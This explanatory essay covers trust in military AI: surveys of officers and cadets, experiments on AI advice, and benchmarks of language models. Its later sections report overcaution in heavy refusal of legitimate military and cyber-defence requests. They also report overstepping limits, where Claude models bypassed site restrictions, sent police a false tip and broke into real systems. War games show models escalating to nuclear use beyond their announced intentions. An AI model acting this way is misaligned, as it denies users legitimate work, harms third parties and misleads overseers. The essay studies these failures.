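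*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of over-reliance. In an error of commission, people act on wrong advice from a machine, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. In an error of omission, they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, which could let a real missile through. Under-reliance can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, killing everyone on board. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

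Making a system more accurate does not necessarily prevent over-reliance, because users who have never seen it fail have little reason to check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more over-reliance errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Few researchers have measured soldiers' trust in autonomous weapons. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) narrowed more than 10,000 search results on autonomous weapons to 45 papers. More than half are position papers. Cools and Maathuis class only three as surveys, one of them on the American public's attitudes.

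### Controllers who wanted a pilot overhead

The survey that provoked the most argument was about remotely piloted drones. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 American troops whether they would prefer a crewed or an uncrewed aircraft in various situations. Some were controllers, who direct air strikes close to friendly troops, and others were observers, who help with targeting. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that an uncrewed aircraft can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use one for that mission.

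Sixty-three per cent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, and almost 90 per cent did when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. In interviews, controllers chose one A-10 attack jet with a pilot inside over ten remotely piloted A-10s.

In *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, Askonas and Howard (2018) suspect that unfamiliarity explains much of the controllers' preference for crewed aircraft. Howard had directed strikes in Iraq as a controller. Few controllers outside special operations units could have worked with armed drones before about 2010. On the A-10 question, they suggest that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. They also compare the preference with the friendly-fire record in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they know of one documented drone strike on American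 troops and dozens by crewed aircraft, though crewed aircraft were also more numerous.

*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group that included senior drone pilots, compares the survey with what controllers had done. It reports that more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes in the battle for Sirte, in Libya, were "danger-close", some within 25 metres of friendly forces. A ground commander must explicitly approve such a strike. In Manbij, in Syria, Predators and Reapers fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and accounted for about 40 per cent of coalition strikes. The group also criticised the survey's sample, because observers are not certified to direct strikes and about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft.

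This record shows that controllers were willing to use drones, which is what Macdonald and Schneider mean by trust. It is weaker evidence of what controllers preferred, because their choice also depends on which aircraft is overhead and what it carries. A Hellfire has a small warhead, so a Reaper crew could attack an enemy 30 metres from friendly troops when a jet's bomb would have endangered those troops. Most of the strikes also came after the survey, and attitudes may have changed in between.

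Neither side measured trust in autonomy. A human crew flies a Reaper and talks to the controller by radio, so a controller who preferred the A-10 was choosing a pilot in the aircraft over a remote one. Anderson and colleagues make this point themselves, and expect controllers to deal very differently with an automated combat aircraft.

### Which AI weapons senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes closer to autonomous weapons. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated each one from strong distrust to strong trust. The descriptions varied nine features at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature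 changed the ratings. The table gives some of the averages on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

| Feature in the description | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
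| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |

Full autonomy lowered officers' trust by 0.09 compared with shared control, or about a third of a point on the original five-point scale. The highest number of civilian deaths lowered it by 0.31, or more than a full point. Officers were especially wary of fully autonomous systems that carry out strikes. One officer wrote of systems without a human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 ..." Whether China, Russia or an ally had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to their trust.

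These officers were cautious rather than hostile. Even fully autonomous systems scored above neutral on average, and only the outcome with the most civilian deaths in the table lowered the score below neutral. The officers also trusted American regulation about as much as international regulation, so the result supports oversight in general more than international oversight in particular.

It is less clear that the ratings measure trust. Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. But officers would give a low rating to a weapon that always killed hundreds of civilians because they disapproved of it, even though it would be perfectly predictable. The descriptions also included what the technology had achieved, which a commander doesn't know when deciding whether to use it. The survey's nine features did not include how often the weapon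 failed to attack a real target. Precision meant few wrong identifications, so the nearest equivalent was the technology's contribution to the mission. A high contribution raised trust by only about 0.05.

*Trust but verify*, Lushenko's earlier account of the survey for the Modern War Institute, reports that nearly 100 officers, who do not represent the whole US military, gave more than 800 ratings. It uses their answers as evidence about weapons on the battlefield, while the 2026 article applies them to strategic decisions in a crisis. The answers are better evidence about the battlefield, because the officers read about Army forces using a technology in combat.

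A month later, Lushenko asked similar questions of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. The cadets trusted AI-enabled weapons more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept wrong identifications, particularly when the weapon contributed most to the mission. A young lieutenant and the colonel above might therefore disagree about where to set a weapon's threshold.

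There is less evidence from other countries. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study of senior British officers found that their attitudes to military AI depended on much the same considerations. Austin Wyatt and Jai Galliott have surveyed Australian officer cadets about autonomous weapons, and other researchers have studied Korean soldiers. Modern War Institute describes the Australian and Korean research as more descriptive than experimental and not specifically about trust, so it cannot show which features of a weapon would change soldiers' attitudes.

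### Cadets who had to accept or overrule an AI

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, used an AI's advice. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. Some of these advisers were described as having undergone "extensive testing and training", and others as still being tested.

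Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 on 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that over-reliance varied with knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident. For comparison with the cadets, the researchers selected the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed the AI in switching to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, and the young civilians 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in which the AI was right, about half the total. In rounds where it was wrong, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

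The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the gap, but they do not claim to have proved it. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took part before ChatGPT made AI familiar. In untimed practice rounds, they identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, close to chance, while the cadets identified 77 per cent. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it.

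Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that aversion was far more common than over-reliance in both groups. That conclusion looks doubtful, because the paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted a person's first answer, yet its count for cadets seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with them. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they would produce about 524 rounds of AI advice in all, close to the 516 that the paper counts.

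If so, most of the "rejections" were probably not rejections. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice, they had already identified the aircraft correctly in about 200 of those 258 rounds and had nothing to change. Only about 30 of the 229 recorded rejections would then be cases in which a cadet was wrong and refused to be corrected. This estimate is rough, since the cadets may have been less accurate under time pressure. But the published figure cannot show that officers under-rely on AI more than they over-rely on it, or that cadets are as averse to it as civilians.

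The adviser in the experiment was right half the time on questions with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing, so a competent cadet in the easier rounds did best to ignore it. Cadets mostly did, but across the experiment they changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6 per cent otherwise. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favour, and officers should give weight to testing. But the label in this case was no guide to accuracy, so it increased the cadets' reliance without giving them better advice. A commander who relies on a certificate could make the same mistake if the tests behind it were poor.

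### Stated trust and actual reliance

Asking officers how much they trust AI is not enough to show whether they will overrule a weapon. Kahn and colleagues asked cadets and civilians seven questions about AI and combined each person's answers into a trust score between 0 and 1. The cadets averaged 0.61 and the civilians 0.59, but the civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. A person's trust score did not significantly predict whether they would follow wrong advice.

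On individual questions, more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the civilians clearly agreed. The cadets were also more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. A single score combines these attitudes, so it can't show whether someone who likes a technology also believes what it reports about an aircraft.

Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers may approve weapons they do not trust. An officer might approve a weapon because of orders or because the alternative is worse, then hold it back or constantly overrule it. A survey that asked only about approval would miss this distrust.

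Sensors can measure an operator's trust more accurately than questionnaires. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to measure pilots' trust by giving them other work to do in the cockpit while automation flew the aircraft. Researchers could then record how often a pilot looked up to check on the flying. Frequent checking suggests low trust, whatever the pilot writes on a questionnaire afterwards. To judge whether that trust is too high or too low, researchers must also measure how well the automation flies.

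### After a visible mistake

Civilian experiments suggest that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They also lost confidence in it faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

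It is uncertain whether officers react the same way. Lushenko cites research in which people's high initial trust in AI declined as it made errors, but his own survey measured trust at only one point in time. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst, so they did not start out distrusting the AI more. But the researchers describe giving feedback on whether an answer was right only during practice, so the experiment could not show how cadets would treat an AI after learning it had made an error.

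Reacting more harshly to a machine's error than to a person's can be rational, because drones that share software also share its errors. The reaction becomes algorithm aversion when a commander stops using the drones even in conditions where they do better than people.

Experience is the most commonly suggested remedy, and Macdonald and Schneider looked for its effect. On average, only 20 per cent of the strikes their respondents had directed involved uncrewed aircraft. Those with more of this experience were slightly more likely to prefer drones, but the difference could easily have been chance. The share who preferred drones doubled among those who had more contact than average with drone crews, in person or by telephone, but this result was not statistically significant either. The survey therefore does not show that experience builds trust, but it does not rule out a moderate effect.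 Anderson and colleagues argue from their own careers that drone crews earned controllers' trust over years of fighting.

If distrust is justified, better equipment may reduce it more than familiarity would. CNAS (2018) replied to Macdonald and Schneider that building better drones could solve many of the troops' concerns. One concern was the "soda straw" view, in which drone pilots see sharp video of a small area but not the surroundings that would help them make sense of it.

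Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective explanations make users engage critically with an AI's output and check it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For a gun crew with a minute to decide, a screen that prompts them to check whether a contact is descending towards a friendly air base may be more useful than a paragraph on how the software classified it.

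### Success rates and dispositions

These studies do not settle what an officer would have to know about an autonomous weapon to be justified in trusting it. Heather Roff and David Danks took up this question in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2018, distinguishing two kinds of trust. The first rests only on how predictable or reliable a thing is, and suits ordinary equipment. The second is the deeper trust that people place in one another, which rests on understanding the other person's values, beliefs and dispositions (stable tendencies to act in certain ways).

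Roff and Danks argue that trust based on predictability is not enough for a truly autonomous weapon, because the weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers trust an experienced comrade in situations new to both of them because they know roughly how that comrade decides. They would need similar knowledge of the weapon, but Roff and Danks think military procurement and training give them no chance to gain it.

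A commander needs to know more than a weapon's success rate. Two hypothetical drones might each attack the right target 95 times in 100. The first makes its five errors when heavy rain blurs its camera, and the second makes its five when someone runs away from it, because its software treats running as hostile. A commander could use the first in a crowded town on a dry day, but should not use the second there. In a country where neither drone had operated, the success rates might no longer hold, but it would still be useful to know that the second tends to attack people who run.

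Soldiers, however, rely on many machines they do not understand. Few could explain how a satellite receiver computes a position or how a jet engine's controls work, and they do not need to know either machine's "beliefs" to use it safely. In *The Devil You Know*, US Navy officers Clark and McLemore (2019) similarly argue that operators can trust a well-tested AI weapon with narrow, specific tasks that follow predictable rules, but should not trust it with anything else. They note that uncrewed aircraft can already land on aircraft carriers, a task that once required highly trained pilots.

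The objection succeeds against the idea that every user must understand a weapon's inner workings. It is weaker against the need to know how the weapon tends to behave, because users of a satellite receiver do know its important tendencies. They know that it loses its position indoors and under jamming, which they learned from experience and manuals without studying the electronics. In *Trust in the Machine*, written when she was a US Navy commander, Montgomery (2019) takes a position in between, arguing that people must be able to predict a machine's actions, trace how it reached them, and understand how its judgements differ from a human's.

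Restricting weapons to narrow tasks also has a drawback, which Montgomery illustrates with a fictional attack on the destroyer USS Nitze in the South China Sea. The ship's Aegis system could have fired by itself, but the captain had set it to require permission, as is normal in peacetime. The crew had less than five seconds to respond and lost the ship. Montgomery argues more broadly that the Navy trains people to trust human judgement in peacetime and would expect them to trust the machine in war, perhaps only hours later.

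### Commanders nobody has tested

The West Point cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded troops in battle. They received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for taking part, and no lives depended on their answers. Lushenko's officers had decades of service, but they judged imaginary weapons at a desk, without the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Stress could change the results in either direction. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed its screen, while the crew of the Vincennes rejected its system's data.

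Using cadets in place of commanders probably also biases the results. In Lushenko's surveys, cadets trusted AI weapons more than senior officers did, so experiments on cadets may overstate how readily a commander would use one. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and people later in their careers.

None of these experiments tested Chinese officers. The nine-country experiment included urban adults in China, but civilians are a poor guide to how officers behave, given how differently American cadets and young civilians behaved in the same task. American planners who assume that Chinese commanders will hand more decisions to machines therefore do so without comparable data.

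Trust in AI was still an unresolved problem in the US Air Force in September 2026. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, will require new doctrine, training and permissions. Experts in *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) add that the military must prepare for enemy agents that are fast, reckless and less closely supervised. That creates pressure to trust American agents sooner. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* suggests that troops may be less inclined than their peers to use and trust AI tools at work.

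*Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, expects simulations and exercises to build trust between operators and collaborative combat aircraft, the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. Unlike the Patriot crews' set drills, these exercises should include the weather, jamming and decoys that make a drone fail. Instructors should score pilots on when they overrule the drone and when they follow it.

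## Experiments on AI models that refuse military requests or act without being asked

Practice teaches officers what to expect from a system only if it behaves much the same way next time. That consistency is harder to ensure with large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to respond to requests in ordinary language. Armed forces are adopting these models for work that precedes an attack. In January 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", according to Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war*.

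Engineers can read a conventional weapon's limits in its code, but nobody can list in advance every request a language model will decline. The model's limits come largely from training, in which developers teach it to decline certain kinds of request and it generalizes to requests that were not in the training data. Companies may also add separate filters.

A model's refusal to answer a question about ambushes is different from a munition's failure to attack a tank. But if a model has to turn an officer's order into instructions for a weapon, its refusal can stop the attack, just as a broken part can.

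### Questions that models were likely to refuse

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 questions to 34 models. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in special forces, wrote the questions, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers counted outright refusals separately from vague replies, blank replies and claims not to know the answer. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

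The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which develops AI for the military and would benefit if buyers decided that general-purpose models were unusable. But they also published a poor result for one of their own products. EdgeRunner 20B, a military version of an OpenAI model, refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, almost as many as the original, which refused 97.0 per cent. A model sold for military use can therefore keep the limits of the civilian model it was built from.

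The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates do not show how often models would refuse ordinary military requests. The model that refused most often rejected about 98 per cent of the questions. Defense One reports this figure as the rate at which well-known models reject military commanders' orders, but it comes from only one model, and the test did not include orders.

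The differences between models and settings are more informative. Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6 per cent of the questions with its reasoning mode off and 83.3 per cent with it on. When the researchers had other AI models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions, the refusal rate of Command R+ fell from 80.8 to 30.1 per cent, while that of GPT-5.2 fell only from 95.2 to 80.5 per cent. An officer who knew a model's refusal rate on one set of questions could not safely assume it would be the same on a similar set.

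Models also differ in whether they identify military targets, a task closer to the use of weapons. Terrill (2026) reports in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* that researchers at Vals AI found about half of commercial models do so when asked directly. A force that changed its supplier might find that the new model does not answer a request the old one did.

### When stating one's authority makes refusal more likely

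*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to refuse a request when told it was authorised, the opposite of what an officer might expect. The study used 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them, counting evasive and uselessly general replies as refusals.

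The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students mentioned their authority or defensive role (for example, "I'm on the blue team") and 11.6 per cent of the others. Students may have been more likely to mention these things when asking for something sensitive, which could explain the gap. To test this, the researchers removed the mentions and resubmitted the requests, and refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. The published rates imply that only about 130 requests included such mentions, so the drop amounts to about ten refusals. This is fairly good evidence that the mentions led to some of the refusals, but a poor guide to how often they would do so elsewhere.

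The researchers suggest that models may have learned to treat claims of authority as a warning sign because attackers often make false ones. A model that reads only text cannot check whether such a claim is true. A military network could verify the user's identity, but this would help only if the model's developers had taught it to rely on that check.

Avoiding certain words would not reliably prevent refusals. Models refused requests with terms such as "exploit" or "payload" more often, but these terms and mentions of authority predicted individual refusals poorly. Given one refused and one answered request, a program using only these features identified the refused one 57 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A program using a numerical representation of the whole request succeeded 83 per cent of the time. The models seem to respond to a request's general resemblance to harmful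 ones, which is difficult to turn into a rule soldiers could follow.

A student whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the job by hand, but an AI agent working alone may be unable to do either. Campbell and colleagues warn that such an agent could fail and still report the task complete. The models refused 34.3 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software and 43.8 per cent of requests to strengthen a system's defences. If these refusals were independent, an agent that had to do both tasks would finish about 37 per cent of the time.

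A military agent's standing instructions would probably mention its authority, and doing so made refusals more common in this study. Its designers could have it alert a person after a refusal, so that the refusal only delays the task instead of ending it. That would help less in air defence, where a crew may have a minute or less to act.

### Why the lowest refusal rate is not the best

Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR 2025*, tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. In one question, the model must choose what limits an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the expected harm must not be excessive relative to the military advantage, and that the attackers must take feasible precautions.

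No model refused more than 1.7 per cent of the questions, and most refused none. GPT-5 Mini answered all 519, though it had refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions. The most likely reason for the difference is that Johns and colleagues removed violent wording to avoid triggering safety filters, while the veterans looked for questions that would trigger them.

Average accuracy ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, so even the best models answered about 24 questions wrongly. A wrong answer about whether an attack is lawful may do more harm than a refusal, because a refusal alerts the officer to a problem. Every question was legitimate, so a perfect score for refusals does not show that a model would refuse to help with an atrocity.

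*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, shows how to detect such a model. It tested 19 models on 141 research requests in sets of three. Each set applied the same task to a harmless, a borderline and a "dual-use" biological target, meaning one that could also help someone cause harm. The benchmark also included 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse, each submitted five times. Three models each refused only one of these 75 attempts. They also refused almost none of the harmless requests, so a ranking that rewarded low refusal rates would have put them near the top.

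The researchers combined both errors into one score, Youden's J, which here is the share of dual-use requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. However, the dual-use requests described legitimate research, and whether a model should refuse them is debatable, so the last column of the table recalculates J from the 15 requests that models should refuse.

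| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Refused when it should | J, dual-use | J, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
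| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Gemini looks poor on the published measure but almost as good as Grok on the recalculated one. Fifteen requests are too few to rank the models precisely, but the change shows that a combined score is only as good as the decision about what a model should refuse. Military lawyers and commanders would have to make that decision for a weapon.

J also treats the two error rates as equally important, which commanders may not. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 1,000 requests, ten of which it should refuse. A model with Llama's error rates would comply with essentially all 1,000 and be right 99 per cent of the time. A model with Grok's would refuse all ten bad requests and about 30 legitimate ones, and be right 97 per cent of the time. Grok's behaviour is still preferable if complying with one bad request does more than three times as much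 harm as refusing one legitimate request. Setting a weapon's decision threshold involves the same trade-off.

An update can change these rates without warning. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3 per cent of the harmless requests, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6 per cent. Both versions refused all the dual-use requests. Weidener and colleagues think that a filter in Anthropic's service, rather than the model, may produce many of these refusals. If so, a military version without the filter could behave quite differently from the tested one.

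### Actions nobody requested

Models can also exceed their instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool.

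Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The same model had answered 93 per cent of the ARMOR questions correctly and refused about 1 per cent. Nobody could have predicted the tip from either figure, because the test only asked the model to choose answers.

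A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), reports that Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence". When Claude could not finish a task within its limits, it worked around them instead of stopping. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of this behavior. Persistence would be especially dangerous in a weapon, because Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot finish its task within its limits to stop or consult an operator.

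Claude's actions were more serious in tests of its hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If the runs were independent, the results are consistent with an underlying rate of about 11 to 35 per cent.

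Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, so the models might not have behaved better had they known the truth.

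In these four cases, the models were only trying to solve the exercise, and sometimes they tried to stop. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for a commander, because an autonomous weapon would have orders to attack something.

Such incidents appear to be rare, but their rate is not yet known. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts contained enough signs of internet access, or similar warning signs, to warrant a closer look, so dividing the four incidents by 481 million would give a meaninglessly low rate.

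### Choosing force in a war game

War games give a model more freedom than a questionnaire does, without real consequences. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

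Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Once Claude's actions had reached nuclear levels, most of them were more aggressive than it had announced, so its stated intentions would have misled an officer who relied on them.

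GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that had them. But a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 restrained, and real engagements usually have deadlines.

GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Gemini itself chose all-out nuclear war once. The game also put every player in a nuclear crisis that the player could win or lose, which may have discouraged concessions. No people played, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done better.

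Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less use of nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models. In crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Payne's result differs partly because his games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance on each independent turn would produce nuclear use in about 28 per cent of games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the scenarios, the options and the chance to react to an opponent.

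The models were also inconsistent. The researchers submitted every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers matched for 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five attempts. A consistent model is not necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent in crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

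Other changes that should not matter can also affect the advice. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations from 2025 in which models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. League and Dawson (2026), who ran their own war game, acknowledge in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes such escalation.

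### From text to weapons

GPT-5.2 was tested in three of these studies. It refused 95 per cent of the veterans' questions, but in the nuclear benchmark it failed to give a valid answer less than once in 200 times. In Payne's games it used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly two-thirds of its matches. Someone who had seen only one of these results would have badly misjudged the others, even though the three tests, all conducted in text, are far more like one another than any of them is like a weapon.

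Refusal rates for language models are irrelevant to some weapons, such as a drone whose image classifier labels what its camera sees and has no training in declining requests. They matter more for a model that interprets orders, ranks targets or assigns them to drones. But that model's instructions, data and tools could change its behaviour, and Jensen and colleagues recommend evaluating each configured system separately. The ARMOR questions also leave out uncertain sensors, enemy deception and broken communications, so Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence of readiness for autonomous use.

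Failures in text-based tests are still useful evidence. If a model changes its answer when someone reorders the options, or works around a limit on a website, designers have good reason to look for the same behaviour in a weapon that uses the model. A good result is weaker evidence, because the test may not have included the wording, deadline or tool that would have caused a failure. Matlin (2026) similarly argues in *Position* that strategic war games can expose a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe for consequential use.

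A more relevant experiment would test the model in the complete system, with simulated weapons and orders in a unit's own words. The orders would include lawful ones, ones the model should refuse, and ones it could not carry out within the limits set. Testers would repeat each order and count three errors: refusing a lawful order, obeying an order it should refuse, and taking a step nobody ordered. Youden's J covers only the first two, so a model could score perfectly and still leave its assigned area to finish a task. Testers should also record what the officer sees after a refusal, because a quick warning may leave time to use another weapon, while a false report of success would not.

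## Whether a weapon should be able to refuse, and who may set its limits

Commanders want weapons that carry out lawful orders every time. But armies expect soldiers to refuse some orders, and a weapon that replaces a soldier removes that safeguard unless its designers build in a substitute.

### The duty to disobey

Under customary international law, soldiers must disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Countries differ on which other orders a soldier may disobey. Grimal and Pollard report in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021) that American soldiers may disobey only when the act is clearly unlawful, while German practice also requires orders to respect human dignity and be of "use for service".

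An order to shell a hospital might pass from a colonel through a battery commander to a gun crew, and any of them can stop it by refusing. If an autonomous weapon replaces the crew, fewer people can refuse. The officers who order and launch the attack still have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, so this check disappears completely only if machines replace everyone below the person giving the order.

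Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to call off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. An F-15E crew over Kosovo called off an attack for this reason with three seconds left. If a weapon is out of radio contact after launch, only the weapon itself could call off the attack.

An autonomous weapon sent to destroy a rocket launcher might find a school bus instead and hold its fire, as its commander would want. It might also disobey its commander by holding fire when knowingly ordered to attack the bus. Few people object to the first kind of restraint. Most of the argument is about the second, although the same software might have to provide both.

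### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, proposed the best-known design for such software in the 2000s. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It stands between the software that plans an attack and the weapon that carries it out:

1. The planning software proposes an attack and passes on what the sensors have detected.
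2. The governor tests the proposal against coded constraints, which programmers derive from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Some forbid an attack, and others identify what the mission requires the weapon to attack.
3. If the attack breaks a prohibition, or nothing in the mission calls for it, the governor suppresses it.
4. If the attack passes, the governor weighs the expected civilian harm against the target's military value and looks for a less harmful way to strike. If it finds no acceptable option, it suppresses the attack.

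Designers must also decide whether a person may overrule the governor. Letting an operator stop an attack that the governor has approved adds a safeguard. But if the operator can also force through an attack that it has suppressed, an officer intent on an unlawful attack would override the veto. Without that power, though, the operator could not make the weapon fire if the governor misidentified an enemy missile as an airliner. A designer could require two people to agree before overruling a veto, and have the weapon record their names.

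The governor relies on accurate information, so a rule against attacking school buses will not protect a bus that the classifier has labelled a rocket launcher. Rules about place, time and type of ammunition are easier to enforce because a machine can measure them. Whether civilian harm would be "excessive" is a judgement, which somebody has to turn into numbers before the governor can apply it.

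### Robot rules of engagement

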